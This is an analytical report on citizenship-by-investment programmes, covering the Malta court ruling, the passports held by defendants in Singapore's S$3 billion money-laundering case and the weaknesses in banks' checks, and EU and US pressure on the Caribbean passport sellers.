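On the day of the ruling, the Government of Malta (2025) said it respected the decision and would bring its rules into line. It published a bill on 16 July, which parliament approved unanimously. The new act appeared in the official gazette on 24 July (Chetcuti Cauchi, *Malta Publishes Amendments Aligning with EU Ruling*, 2025). The act ended the investment programme and removed all references to the payments and the agents, according to the home affairs ministry's notice *The Government publishes amendments to the Maltese Citizenship Act, Chapter 188* (2025).

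People who had already bought citizenship appear to have kept it. The judges declared that Malta had broken EU law by running the programme, but they did not cancel any grants or order Malta to do so. Malta has continued to revoke citizenship case by case, for misconduct. In 2026 the agency was still treating Alexander Kuksov as a citizen who might lose his nationality if investigators established wrongdoing, which implies that the ruling had not already ended it.

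The citizenship Malta has already sold is not entirely secure. A Verfassungsblog post argued the day after the judgment that it cast doubt on the legality of earlier grants. Another member state might refuse to recognise a citizenship that Malta sold unlawfully, although *Micheletti* limits its power to do so. The court has also required governments to weigh the consequences for the individual before someone loses EU citizenship. Mass revocation would affect thousands of spouses and children, as well as buyers who followed Malta's rules.

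### Citizenship by merit

Foreigners can still become Maltese quickly through a merit-based route, which has existed since 2017 for people who have rendered exceptional services to Malta or humanity. The route used to be very small, with only four applications to the agency in 2024. Of the 13 files the regulator reviewed that year, 11 concerned sport and two medicine. Applicants needed eight months' residence, a home in Malta, two sponsors and the support of an expert board, and paid €1,500 in administrative fees.

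Malta widened the route on 29 July 2025 to include entrepreneurs, technologists and philanthropists, according to Chambers and Partners' *Malta Citizenship by Merit*. Applicants must first live in Malta for a minimum period, and a committee then evaluates their contributions (Mondaq's *Malta Citizenship by Merit Law Explained*). The minister makes the final decision. The bill defined an exceptional contribution as one that is "manifestly superior or adding value", but BDO Malta's *Maltese Citizenship Acquisition Reform* notes that it did not explain what that meant.

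The merit route has no fixed price, so on paper it differs from the old programme in the respect that mattered most to the court. A scientist who moves a laboratory to Malta or a swimmer who competes for it is not buying anything, but a philanthropist's case is harder to distinguish from a purchase. *Maltese Citizenship by Merit*, Andersen Malta's guide for prospective applicants, lists investors among the route's intended applicants and contributions to Maltese philanthropy among the things that can qualify them.

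If the committee judges each gift on its effects and often says no, a large donation is only one part of an applicant's case. But if gifts above a certain size nearly always succeeded, agents and donors would soon notice, and that amount would become the price of citizenship. Malta could show which is happening by publishing the size of successful applicants' donations and the number of donors it turns down. If the European Commission concluded that Malta was selling citizenship again, it could return to court and seek financial penalties, a power described in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-181/23* (2025).

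## Purchased passports at banks in Singapore and in the Prince Group case

On 15 August 2023, police in Singapore arrested ten foreigners in raids across the island on suspicion of laundering the proceeds of organised crime abroad. All ten had Chinese passports, and they reportedly had about 20 others between them, all from countries that have sold citizenship. The prosecutions revealed what several of them told their banks, so the case is a useful test of whether a purchased passport helps someone get past a bank's checks.

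All ten were convicted of money laundering and received sentences of 13 to 17 months, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Tenth Person Sentenced For Forgery And Money Laundering Offences* (2024). Police had seized or frozen more than S$1 billion in assets linked to them, of which the courts confiscated about S$944 million. The S$3 billion often cited for the case covers 27 people, according to The Straits Times' *$3b money laundering case*. The other 17 were outside Singapore and still under investigation in June 2024.

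### Which passports the ten held

The passport information in the table comes from Cheah's *The laundry list*, an inventory that Singapore's Business Times compiled when the last defendant was sentenced. The information on convictions comes from the police.

| Defendant | Passports besides the Chinese one | Convictions besides money laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Qingyuan | Cambodia, Dominica | Using a forged document |
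| Lin Baoying | Cambodia, Dominica, Turkey | Using forged documents |
| Su Baolin | Cambodia | Abetting false representations |
| Su Haijin | Cyprus, and allegedly Cambodia, St Lucia and Turkey | Resisting arrest |
| Su Jianfeng | Vanuatu | Using a forged document |
| Su Wenqiang | Cambodia, Vanuatu | None |
| Vang Shuiming | Turkey, Vanuatu | Using a forged document |
| Wang Baosen | Vanuatu | None |
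| Wang Dehai | Cambodia, Cyprus, Vanuatu | None |
| Zhang Ruijin | St Kitts and Nevis | Using forged documents |

This inventory lists the defendants' passports but does not show how they got them. Surak points out that Cambodia, Cyprus, Dominica, St Kitts, Turkey and Vanuatu all have citizenship by investment programmes, and *Citizenship for sale*, a report in the South China Morning Post, calls the passports "paid-for" in its headline. A purchase is by far the most likely explanation for a Chinese businessman's passport from Dominica or Vanuatu, because few foreigners settle there long enough to be naturalised. The inference is weaker for Cambodia and Turkey, where many more foreigners live, work and marry.

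The inventory also gives no dates, so it doesn't show whether Turkey and Vanuatu overlooked that Vang is wanted by the Chinese authorities. That depends on when each country made him a citizen and when China began looking for him. Five of the ten people had Vanuatu passports, more than from any other seller except Cambodia. This fits the European Commission's findings on Vanuatu's screening, although ten people are too few to rank the sellers.

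Prosecutors used the passports mainly to argue against bail. They told a court that Su Haijin might have up to five and that police had not yet recovered his Cambodian and Turkish ones. American prosecutors had made much the same argument about Sadr.

### What the defendants told their banks

A launderer can satisfy a bank's sensible questions with forged documents, as Su Jianfeng did at Maybank. In December 2020 his account received two payments totalling S$1,999,940, and Maybank asked where the money had come from. He sent the bank a forged contract for the sale of an apartment in the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. He had ordered the forgery from an associate over WhatsApp. Police found that he had been earning a share of the proceeds of an illegal online gambling business, for which he helped with advertising and managed workers.

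His Vanuatu passport did not make this contract more convincing. Maybank had asked about money, and he would have needed the same forgery with a Chinese passport. The bank would have had to check the sale with someone in Dubai independent of him to expose the forgery. Vanuatu's screeners had the same weakness with applicants' forged police certificates.

Other forgeries were meant to explain a family's wealth rather than a single payment. Cheah reports that Su Jianfeng gave the Bank of Singapore and Standard Chartered false annual reports for a company in the Chinese city of Xiamen to suggest that his wife had earned her money honestly. Vang allegedly gave Citibank a forged document from a Chinese bank. Su Baolin was accused of falsely claiming to be executive director of a Chinese company.

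These papers would have drawn the banks' attention to China, undermining any attempt by the defendants to hide their Chinese origins behind a second nationality. Sadr's alleged scheme, by contrast, depended on banks not realising that Iranians were behind his companies. The Singapore defendants mostly needed a respectable explanation for their wealth, which a Chinese business could provide.

Some had professional help. A former Citibank employee allegedly conspired with Su Baolin to cheat Standard Chartered, and a man who had worked for a licensed company-filing agent helped Su Baolin with a forgery. An insider knows what a bank will ask and which documents will satisfy it, and that knowledge is probably more useful to a launderer than another passport.

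Citizenship of Vanuatu or Dominica does not include the right to live in Singapore, so the defendants needed another way to establish themselves there. Wang Baosen's wife allegedly set up a company solely to get herself a permit to work in Singapore, and he lived there as her dependant. One of the charges against Su Jianfeng was that he helped someone make a false declaration in a work-permit application. Another company, of which Lin Baoying and Zhang Ruijin were directors, borrowed from Deutsche Bank.

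### Where the banks' checks failed

On 4 July 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, fined nine firms a total of S$27.45 million over the case. *$3b money laundering case* (Sun and Tan, 2025) reports that Credit Suisse's Singapore branch and the local bank UOB each paid more than S$5 million. Fintech News Singapore lists the other seven as UBS, Citibank, Julius Baer, LGT Bank, UOB Kay Hian, Blue Ocean Invest and Trident Trust. MAS also took action against 18 people who had worked at the firms.

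Most of the firms had adequate policies but applied them badly or inconsistently. Clifford Chance's *Significant AML Developments in Singapore* (2025) reports that MAS found weaknesses in how they had rated customers' risk. Ocorian, a company that sells compliance services, adds that firms had failed to corroborate the source of wealth of high-risk customers. Source of wealth means how someone became rich, which is broader than where a particular payment came from. A bank corroborates a customer's answer by checking it against evidence that the customer did not supply.

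The most damaging finding was that eight of the nine firms had not properly investigated suspicious transactions that their own systems had flagged. Purchased passports cannot explain this failure, because the flags had already given the firms a reason to look more closely at the customers, whatever their nationality.

A purchased passport might have affected the risk ratings. Banks commonly consider a customer's nationality, and a bank that looked only at the passport could have rated a Chinese-born customer as a Cypriot. But a purchased passport could also have made a customer seem riskier, since a cautious bank might well be more wary of a new Vanuatu citizen with no ties to the Pacific than of an ordinary Chinese businessman. In the published summaries of its findings, MAS does not say that any firm misjudged a customer because of his passport.

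Cheah names Maybank, OCBC, CIMB and Standard Chartered as targets of forged documents, but none of them is among the nine firms MAS fined. Being deceived by a customer is not in itself a breach of the rules. But Citibank was both a target and one of the firms fined, so a good forgery does not excuse poor checks.

All nine firms accepted their penalties, and MAS said that this ended its action against financial institutions in the case (Iau, in *Singapore money laundering*). The fines came to less than 1 per cent of the S$3 billion.

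### What the extra passports may have done

A new passport may weaken a bank's checks by changing the spelling of its holder's name. Vang's brother is surnamed Wang, and the spelling "Vang" probably comes from Vang's Turkish papers, because the Turkish alphabet has no W. The change needed no forgery or false statement, but software that compares names letter by letter could miss a Chinese notice about Wang Shuiming. Good screening software allows for variant spellings, and there is no public evidence that any bank missed him for this reason.

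The passports may have been more useful after the trials. Singapore deported Su Baolin and Su Haijin to Cambodia in May 2024 and Vang to Japan on 1 June (Chua, 2024, *Three more men in $3 billion money laundering case deported*). Turkish citizens, unlike Chinese citizens, can normally visit Japan without a visa, so Vang's Turkish nationality may well have saved him from being sent to China, where he was wanted.

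That explanation does not fit Wang Baosen, whom Singapore also sent to Cambodia, although the only passports listed for him are Chinese and Vanuatuan. A deported person can go to any country that will admit him, even if he is not a citizen.

### Chen Zhi and the Prince Group

Cambodia has since proved an unreliable refuge for Chen Zhi, another rich man from China. He founded the Prince Group, one of Cambodia's largest conglomerates, with interests in hotels and resorts. The United States indicted and sanctioned him in October 2025 over an alleged network of online scams. The group has denied wrongdoing.

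Chinese police escorted Chen from Phnom Penh to China on 7 January 2026, and two alleged associates followed in April and June, according to Global Times' *Documentary discloses the moments when hoods removed* (2026). The Chinese state-owned newspaper repeats allegations that the group lured workers with false job advertisements, tortured them and made them trick victims into sending cryptocurrency. It calls Chen a ringleader, which is an accusation, not a court's finding.

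Zhang (2026), in *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*, reported in July that Chen faced a new count that could carry the death penalty. The word "charges" may overstate how far the case had got. Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, reported that the authorities had formally approved his arrest on 6 July. In China, prosecutors approve an arrest during the investigation and decide later whether to send the case to trial.

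Whatever nationalities Chen held did not stop Cambodia from handing him over to China within three months of the American indictment. Choksi stayed in Antigua for years while its government tried to revoke his citizenship. The difference probably has more to do with the two governments and their courts than with the passports, since citizenship protects a wanted man only while the state that granted it respects his rights, either willingly or because its judges force it to.

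Chen's case is much weaker evidence about banks. The Singapore prosecutions established what Su Jianfeng told Maybank and which document he used to support it. Chen's indictment for fraud does not by itself show that he deceived anyone with a second nationality. To draw a similar lesson from his case, one would need to know which passport he showed when he opened each account, which other nationalities he disclosed and what the bank then asked him.

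### How a second nationality can hide an identity

On 22 November 2023, three months after the arrests in Singapore, the FATF and the OECD published their report on the misuse of citizenship and residence programmes. The report grew out of a call by FATF ministers in April 2022 for more attention to corruption. American and British officials led the work, and several states that sell citizenship took part, including Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, Malta and St Lucia.

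The FATF and OECD use the term "identity laundering" for acquiring a second identity that a search will not connect with the first. The new passport may carry another name, or details that differ slightly from those in the holder's older documents. It is usually genuine, so a bank that checks it for forgery will find nothing wrong.

Someone can acquire a second identity before committing a crime and keep his original identity unconnected to the crime. He can then make his assets harder to trace by naming the second identity as the beneficial owner of a company, meaning the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it.

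Border officers can often identify a cancelled passport that a state has failed to recover, but banks and firms that set up companies may have no way to do so. A former citizen could therefore keep using the passport to open accounts until its printed expiry date.

The report also describes fraud in the payment itself, which can defeat a check on the source of funds. In Cyprus, some buyers paid far more than the market price for property to reach the legal minimum, and the developer later returned part of the money to a foreign account. In Britain, whose programme sold residence, one couple charged applicants £200,000 to make them appear to have invested £1 million. A company controlled by the husband lent the £1 million on condition that it went to a company controlled by the wife, and the applicants never controlled it. An official who saw only the transfer into the qualifying investment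 would have been examining the couple's money instead of the applicant's.

FATF and the OECD suggest that states that sell citizenship mark the passports of buyers and print all the holder's former names in them. Banks could then question buyers without troubling native citizens. Banks that tried to follow FinCEN's 2014 advice about St Kitts could not do this. Older passports would remain unmarked until they expired or the state replaced them.

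The report proposes steps that banks can already take. They should ask every new client to disclose all nationalities and passports. A client who identifies himself with a purchased passport should also produce his original birth certificate and any passport from his country of birth. The bank could then label his accounts, including those of companies he owns, and review them periodically. These steps work well against a client who hopes that nobody will ask, but are less effective against one who lies, because banks have no worldwide register of people's nationalities to check.

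The report's recommendations are not binding, and the industry was unimpressed. Abbas replied in *How to Interpret the FATF-OECD Report* that most residence programmes and nearly all citizenship programmes already had the recommended safeguards. This is true of some safeguards, such as the use of outside vetting firms, but it is too generous as a general claim, since many of the countries surveyed did not include monitoring after approval in their programmes.

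### Misstating tax residence

A purchased citizenship can also help someone hide money from the tax authorities at home. The OECD developed the Common Reporting Standard in 2014, at the request of the G20 group of large economies, to make tax evasion through foreign accounts harder. Banks identify each customer's country of tax residence and report the accounts of foreign residents to their own government, which sends the information to that country once a year. More than 110 jurisdictions take part.

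The weak point is that customers declare their own tax residence. A bank may rely on the declaration unless it knows, or has reason to know, that the declaration is wrong. It has reason to know if a reasonably prudent person would question the declaration. According to the OECD's *CRS-related Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), banks need not do a legal analysis, but they must compare the declaration with whatever else they learned when opening the account. Someone with a power of attorney can make the declaration for the customer.

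Suppose a woman who lives and owes tax in India buys citizenship of St Kitts and Nevis and opens an account in Singapore. She shows the bank her new passport and says that she is resident for tax only in St Kitts. The bank's report then goes to St Kitts, and the Indian tax authorities do not learn about the account. Her passport is genuine, but she has lied about where she lives. A passport does not prove residence, though a busy clerk may treat it as if it did.

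She could tell this lie without buying anything, but the purchase gives her papers to support it. The OECD's *Residence/Citizenship by investment schemes* mentions identity cards and certificates of residence as well as passports. Someone who moves to St Kitts and stops being resident in India can make the same declaration truthfully.

The OECD examined more than 100 programmes to find those best suited to such a scheme. It treats a programme as potentially high-risk if it gives access to an income tax rate below 10 per cent on financial assets held abroad and does not require at least 90 days in the country. Both conditions matter because most people who want to hide an account would prefer to stay where they are and pay little tax on it. The joint report with the FATF counts 22 such programmes. One sentence in that report describes all programmes as high-risk, but this looks like a mistake,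 since the OECD states in its guidance that not all are.

The OECD's first list included all five Caribbean sellers, Cyprus, Malta and Vanuatu. It did not include Turkey or Cambodia, although several of the Singapore defendants had passports from one or both. The list measures how useful a programme is for avoiding tax reports, so a bank that used it as a guide to money laundering would miss some of the passports launderers have used.

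Banks must take the list into account when they judge a customer's declaration. If a customer claims residence in a listed country and the bank has doubts, the OECD suggests four questions:

- Did you obtain residence rights under a citizenship or residence by investment scheme?
- Do you hold residence rights anywhere else?
- Did you spend more than 90 days in any other jurisdiction during the previous year?
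- Where did you file personal income tax returns for that year?

The last two questions are the most useful, because the customer can back up the answers with travel records and tax returns. In the example above, the woman would have to admit that she lived in India or tell further lies, which the bank could check against her address, telephone number and card payments. But the OECD only suggests the questions, and a bank that accepts the answers without checking them has little more than a record of what the customer said.

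### When banks treat a purchased passport as a warning

A purchased passport can also make a bank more suspicious. In a 2014 advisory, FinCEN told American banks to look out for St Kitts passports. Daphne Caruana Galizia assumed in her complaint about Pilatus Bank that Maltese banks turned such customers away. Australia's tax office tells financial institutions to consider the OECD's list (ATO's *What is the Common Reporting Standard*), and at least one commercial bank has put the four questions on a form for new customers.

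A bank in Turkey acted on this kind of suspicion. In 2023 a man who said he was in the country as a tourist asked to use an account, inactive since 2017, to buy property. He then tried to make a payment described as an immigration appointment fee. The bank reported him to Turkey's financial intelligence unit, which found that he had been involved in crime and money laundering abroad. The authorities stopped him from applying for citizenship, according to FATF/OECD. The contradiction in his story may have alarmed the bank more than the prospect of his becoming a citizen. Even so, the bank noticed something that would have been useful to the officials screening him, and reported it in time.

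Suspicion of passport buyers can extend to the whole country that sold the passports. When foreign banks close the accounts of that country's banks, payments become harder for everyone there, including people with no connection to the programme.

It is hard to say how often banks turn away passport buyers, because banks seldom publish their reasons for refusing customers. The ten people convicted in Singapore and their associates had money in 159 bank accounts there, so their extra passports did not shut them out of its banks. But police could seize only accounts that banks had agreed to open, so the seizures do not show how often banks refused a customer over a Dominican passport.

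## European and American pressure on the Caribbean programmes

Much of what the five Caribbean countries sell is entry to other countries, so foreign governments can damage the programmes by restricting travel. The United States and the EU first asked for better checks on buyers. In late 2025 both also objected to the sale of citizenship to people who do not live on the islands or have no real link with them, an objection that better checks cannot resolve.

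### The six principles

On 25 February 2023 the five prime ministers met American officials, led by the Treasury, in St Kitts and accepted six principles that the Americans had proposed. According to the joint statement in the Investment Migration Council's *US-Caribbean* (2023), each state promised to:

- refuse to process an application from anyone whom another of the five had turned down, and tell the others about its own refusals
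- interview applicants, in person or by video
- have its financial intelligence unit check every application
- audit its programme every year or every two years to international standards
- ask law-enforcement agencies to help recover revoked or recalled passports
- suspend applications from Russians and Belarusians

Four of the states had already stopped accepting Russians and Belarusians. Grenada, which took them after extra checks, agreed to stop on 31 March 2023.

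Sharing refusals makes it harder for a rejected buyer to try the next island. But someone who withdraws because he expects a refusal may never appear on the shared record, and sellers outside the group, such as Vanuatu and Turkey, do not take part. In a presentation to member states, *Citizenship by investment programs (CBIPs)* (2025), the European Commission also objected that video interviews provide no biometric check, so the interviewer cannot be sure who is on the screen.

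The Americans did not ask the islands to stop selling citizenship. They recognised that the programmes "provide a legitimate service" and that dismantling them would badly damage the islands' economies. They also did not ask that buyers live in or visit the country, an omission that later proved important.

### The minimum price

In March 2024 Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada and St Kitts and Nevis agreed to charge at least US$200,000 for citizenship (IMI Daily, *4 of 5 Caribbean CIPs Sign MoU on $200,000 Price Floor*). St Lucia did not agree until June (Bank of Saint Lucia, *Caribbean CBI Reforms*). The minimum applied to all five countries from 1 July 2024, according to the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS, 2024), to which they belong.

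The *Memorandum of Agreement* (2024), printed in the St Lucian newspaper The Voice, defines the price as the money actually received and applied to the investment, after commissions. Suppose a developer advertised a hotel share at US$200,000 and paid the agent a US$60,000 commission, and the agent quietly passed US$50,000 of it back to the buyer. The buyer would have paid a net US$150,000. The share would not qualify under the agreement because only US$140,000 stayed in the project.

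According to UNCTAD's *Investment Policy Monitor*, a United Nations record of investment rules, regulations in Antigua and Grenada now ban discounts, rebates and guaranteed buy-backs, in which a developer promises to repurchase a buyer's share in a project. Antigua also raised its minimum property investment to US$300,000, and UNCTAD reports that Grenada raised the price of a share in a project to US$270,000.

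A higher price does not keep out rich criminals, but it can help screening indirectly. A state that earns more from each buyer can afford to refuse more applicants, and buyers have less reason to choose an island for its price.

The five also promised to keep checking people after approving them, to help one another recover cancelled passports and to tell their parliaments how much they earned from the programmes and how they spent it. They agreed to prohibit advertisements that promise "visa-free access" or show pictures of their passports. But by its own terms the agreement is a statement of intent that no court can enforce, and any state can leave by giving written notice.

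### The regional regulator

The same agreement called for a regional regulator by 30 June 2024. The states missed that deadline and appointed an interim commission instead, according to the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank's *Caribbean Countries Establish Interim Regulatory Commission for Citizenship by Investment Programmes*. In September 2025 their leaders signed an agreement establishing the Eastern Caribbean Citizenship by Investment Regulatory Authority, and all five states have enacted it, according to SKNIS. It is unclear whether the authority had begun supervising the programmes by early December 2026.

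The five governments described the regulator's legislation to the European Commission in August 2025. It covers the regulator's funding and means of enforcement, the collection of biometric data from new applicants, a residence requirement for those approved, and funding for the regional centre that checks names against police databases.

The citizenship units have a basic weakness, which is that they both judge buyers and try to attract them. A regional authority could correct this, but how far it does so will depend partly on its funding, since a fee for each application would also give it a reason to want more applicants. Biometric data should help in any case, because fingerprints would let one island recognise an applicant whom another had refused under a different name.

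The proposed residence requirement looks modest. Outbound Investment, a website for investors, puts it at 30 days within a new citizen's first five years, an average of six days a year. Even a short compulsory visit lets officials meet the buyer and take his fingerprints, but it is much less likely to convince anyone that he has settled on the island, as Malta found with its buyers' short visits.

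### The EU's new law

Until the end of 2025, the EU could suspend a country's visa exemption over its citizenship programme only if it showed that the programme threatened public policy or security. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2441*, adopted on 26 November 2025 and in force since the end of that December, makes the programme itself a sufficient ground if it grants citizenship "in exchange for pre-determined payments or investments" to people without any genuine link to that country.

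This test does not consider how well a state vets its applicants, so a state that catches every criminal can still lose its exemption. EU legislators did, however, cite poor vetting among their reasons for the law. The law also does not define a genuine link, a concept the Court of Justice had avoided relying on when it ruled against Malta. Nobody yet knows whether 30 days in five years would be enough to establish one.

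The European Commission can decide whether to adopt a suspension after one member state notifies it of a programme, or on the basis of its own analysis. If a simple majority of member states notifies it together, the regulation requires it to adopt one.

When the decision is the Commission's own, it must first work with the country to find another solution, and must consider the economic interests at stake and the effect on relations between the two sides. It then submits a draft to a committee of member states. The deadline is two months after a single state's notification about a citizenship programme, or one month in the other two cases. There is a faster procedure for emergencies.

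| Stage | Duration | Who needs a visa |
|---|---|---|
| First suspension | 12 months | Categories of citizens chosen by the Commission, based on their travel documents and other criteria |
| Second suspension | 24 months | All citizens |
| Extension while the EU considers permanent removal | Up to 24 months | All citizens |
| Removal from the visa-free list | Permanent | All citizens |

The Commission must talk to the country throughout the suspension and lift it early if the country solves the problem. If the problem persists, the Commission must move to the second stage, although the European Parliament or the Council can block this move. If the EU has a separate visa-waiver agreement with the country, as it had with Vanuatu, the Council must suspend the agreement too.

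Commission officials told member states in June 2025 that suspension of visa-free travel over a citizenship programme would "not be automatic". The EU does not appear to have suspended it for any of the five Caribbean states by early December 2026.

### What the European Commission found

A Syrian businessman who wants to visit Europe ordinarily applies for a visa at a consulate, where an officer considers whether he is dangerous and whether he is likely to go home. If he buys a Caribbean passport, only the selling state examines him before he travels, and it has little reason to check whether he would overstay in France. The Commission's objection therefore has some merit even when a programme runs good criminal checks.

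The European Commission's *Eighth Report under the Visa Suspension Mechanism*, published on 19 December 2025, called the programmes a "persistent and serious security concern". It cited quick decisions and low refusal rates in 2024: 1.7 per cent in Antigua, 5.3 per cent in St Lucia and 6.5 per cent in Dominica. It left out the higher rates in Grenada (22.1 per cent) and St Kitts (43.9 per cent), which appear only in the accompanying staff paper.

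The total number of passports is uncertain too. The Commission estimated that the five countries had issued about 107,000 through their programmes. But the figures in its staff paper for Antigua, Dominica, Grenada and St Kitts add up to about 137,000, even without figures for St Lucia or for Dominica in 2022. Renewals may account for some of the difference, though the paper does not explain it.

Its findings on nationality expose a more specific weakness. In 2024 the successful applicants to four of the programmes included 531 Syrians, 365 Iraqis and 333 Chinese. The staff paper lists the nationalities that each state excludes, and the lists differ:

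| State | Nationalities excluded, as reported in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Antigua and Barbuda | Afghanistan, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, Sudan, Yemen |
| Dominica | Belarus, northern Iraq, Russia, Yemen; North Korea and Sudan unless the applicant meets certain conditions |
| Grenada | Afghanistan, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Sudan, Yemen |
| St Kitts and Nevis | Afghanistan, Belarus, Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Russia |
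| St Lucia | Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela |

An Afghan whom Grenada would not consider could apply to Dominica or St Lucia. The promise to share refusals would not necessarily stop him, because if he had never applied to Grenada, there would be no refusal to share. None of the five Caribbean programmes excluded Syrians. Dominica has since narrowed one gap between the programmes' rules by suspending most Iranian applications in March 2026.

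These figures show where the buyers came from but not how many were dangerous. Syrians and Iraqis have obvious lawful reasons to want another passport. The Commission did not say how many buyers had travelled to Europe or identify any who had committed a crime there, so its case rests on the opportunity the programmes give dangerous buyers to enter Europe.

### The demand to close by 2028

In its December report, the Commission had already advised the five states to vet applicants properly "pending the discontinuation of those schemes". On 25 June 2026 Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for migration, wrote to Antigua's prime minister, Gaston Browne, asking him to end his country's programme by 1 June 2028. Antigua disclosed the letter and said the other four had received similar ones, according to SKNVibes' *EU Reportedly Urges Caribbean CBI States to End Programmes* (2026). VisasNews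 notes that the Commission has not published the letter, so its terms are known only from Antigua's account.

Brunner reportedly also wanted, by September 2026, a permanent ban on applicants under EU sanctions and stronger vetting for everyone else. Such a ban would not have stopped Hossein Shamkhani, because the EU sanctioned him only after Dominica had made him a citizen.

The Caribbean leaders decided to negotiate. In September they hoped to send a delegation to Brussels, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *OECS leaders seek high-level EU meeting to discuss CBI* (2026). By 10 November St Lucia had sent the EU a written reply, The Rio Times' *St. Lucia Replies to EU Over Passport Sales* (2026) reported. A day later The Rio Times' *Dominica Defends Passport Sales Amid EU Push* (2026) reported that Dominica was defending its income from the programme and seeking a deal. The Commission was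 due to assess the responses in its next report, expected in December 2026.

A closing date could itself weaken screening. Montenegro ended its programme on 31 December 2022 but was still processing old applications two years later, and in 2024 it granted citizenship to 1,282 investors and relatives. If buyers rush to apply to the Caribbean programmes before June 2028, the units will have to vet their largest number of applicants when their governments have little future business left to protect.

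### The American restrictions

President Donald Trump's proclamation *Restricting and Limiting the Entry of Foreign Nationals* (White House, 16 December 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and restricted entry from Antigua and Barbuda and from Dominica. Citizens of the two countries had always needed visas, but most can no longer enter as immigrants or on new visas for business, tourism, study or exchange programmes. Consular officers must also shorten the validity of other temporary visas where the law allows. People who already held valid visas or American permanent residence kept them.

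Trump argued that someone from a country under American travel restrictions could buy a second citizenship and apply for a visa with the new passport. He added that buyers had been able to hide their identity and assets, a concern FinCEN had raised about St Kitts in 2014.

The proclamation newly placed 15 countries under partial restrictions. For 13 of them, Trump cited the share of visitors who had overstayed their visas. For the other two, Antigua and Dominica, he gave only one reason, that each had "historically had CBI without residency". This does not explain why he spared Grenada, St Kitts and St Lucia, whose buyers did not have to live there either. He wrote that many details behind his decisions were classified, so he may have had reasons that are not public.

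The decision surprised Antigua. Its ambassador, Ronald Sanders, told The Spokesman-Review that his government had been working with the Treasury, Homeland Security and the State Department to resolve their concerns. Only months earlier, at the fourth meeting on the six principles, the Treasury and its partners had recognised "significant progress". None of the principles required residence, so the islands could have followed all six and still met Trump's description.

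The restrictions also leave open much of the route that Trump described, because a dual national may use a passport from a country that is not on the list. A Syrian cannot avoid the restrictions by buying Dominican citizenship, since Trump restricted both countries. If he buys citizenship of St Kitts, he can still apply for a visa as a Kittitian. A Chinese buyer of Dominican citizenship can use his Chinese passport, but someone born in Dominica who has no other nationality has only a Dominican passport to use.

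### What has changed since January 2026

Trump ordered a review of the restrictions within 180 days of signing the proclamation and every 180 days after that, so the first was due by mid-June. In February 2026 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the United States would review the policy by June. On 2 July Dominica's prime minister, Roosevelt Skerrit, was still asking the United States to reconsider, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Dominica PM urges US to reconsider visa restriction ‘at soonest opportunity’* (2026). Browne then wrote to Trump (Jamaica Gleaner's *Antigua and Barbuda seeks US review of visa restrictions and bond programme* (2026)).

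Visa bonds are a further burden. American consular officers can require visitors from certain countries to deposit between US$5,000 and US$20,000, which they get back if they leave on time. *Trump Administration Makes Visa Bond Programme Permanent; Two Caribbean Nations Included* (Abel, 2026) reports that the government made the scheme permanent on 3 August 2026, and names Antigua and Dominica as the Caribbean Community members affected. *Four Caribbean countries affected as US$20,000 Visa Bond programme made permanent* (Jamaica Observer, 2026) also lists Grenada. Among Antiguans and Dominicans, the bond presumably matters mainly to those who qualify for an exception to the proclamation, which already blocks most new visitor visas.

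On 21 August, a federal judge in New York struck down a separate policy that had suspended visa processing for 75 countries whose citizens the government thought likely to need public assistance, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Federal judge vacates Trump policy that suspended processing of immigration visas* (2026). The ruling did not end the restrictions on Antigua and Dominica.

Skerrit raised the restrictions again in Washington in October and told the State Department that there had been "no basis" for them. They were still in force on 22 October, when the Jamaica Gleaner's *Dominica PM holds bilateral talks with US on visa issue* (2026) reported that he was waiting for an answer, and they appear not to have changed by early December. The next review is due around 11 December.

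### Did the pressure improve screening?

Foreign pressure changed the rules. The islands adopted the interviews, the shared refusals and the minimum price after foreign governments demanded reforms or threatened to restrict travel. Commission officials acknowledged "substantial improvements" in June 2025. It is harder to tell whether the states now catch more unsuitable buyers.

The table uses figures that the five governments gave the Commission. St Lucia's figure for 2023 applications is the regional total minus the other four countries' applications. The earlier averages cover 2015 to 2023, except Dominica's, which covers 2019 to 2022.

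| State | Applications, 2023 | Applications, 2024 | Earlier average refusals per year | Refusals, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigua and Barbuda | 685 | 1,733 | 19 | 30 |
| Dominica | 4,068 | 3,893 | 105 | 255 |
| Grenada | 2,297 | 420 | 28 | 93 |
| St Kitts and Nevis | 1,987 | 223 | 82 | 98 |
| St Lucia | 4,076 | 4,304 | 11 | 227 |

Every state refused more applications in 2024 than in an average earlier year. The change was largest in St Lucia, which refused 151 in the first four months of 2025 alone, more than in the nine years to 2023 combined. Its applications had also grown, but the share it refused rose from 1.3 per cent over those nine years to 5.3 per cent in 2024. This is the best evidence in the figures that a programme became stricter, though a worse set of applicants could also explain the rise.

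The high percentages for Grenada and St Kitts are much less informative. They compare refusals in 2024 with applications received that year, but many of those refusals must concern people who applied in 2023. St Kitts issued 6,437 passports in 2024 but received only 223 applications, so it was still processing earlier ones. As a share of applications from 2023 and 2024 combined, its 98 refusals come to 4.4 per cent and Grenada's 93 come to 3.4 per cent. Those rates are probably too low because they leave out refusals in 2023, but St Kitts was not necessarily rejecting nearly half its applicants.

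Across the region, refusals in 2024 equalled 6.6 per cent of applications. The Commission's previous assessment had put refusal rates at 3 to 6 per cent, according to IMI Daily's *EU Commission Seeks to Make “Investor Citizenship Schemes” Grounds for Visa-Suspension*. The rise is small, and the backlog could account for part of it.

Antigua refused 1.7 per cent of applications in 2024, down from 3.9 per cent between 2015 and 2023, while applications more than doubled. These figures are not evidence that the new checks made Antigua stricter. But some of the 2024 applications may still have been awaiting a decision, so the eventual refusal rate could be higher.

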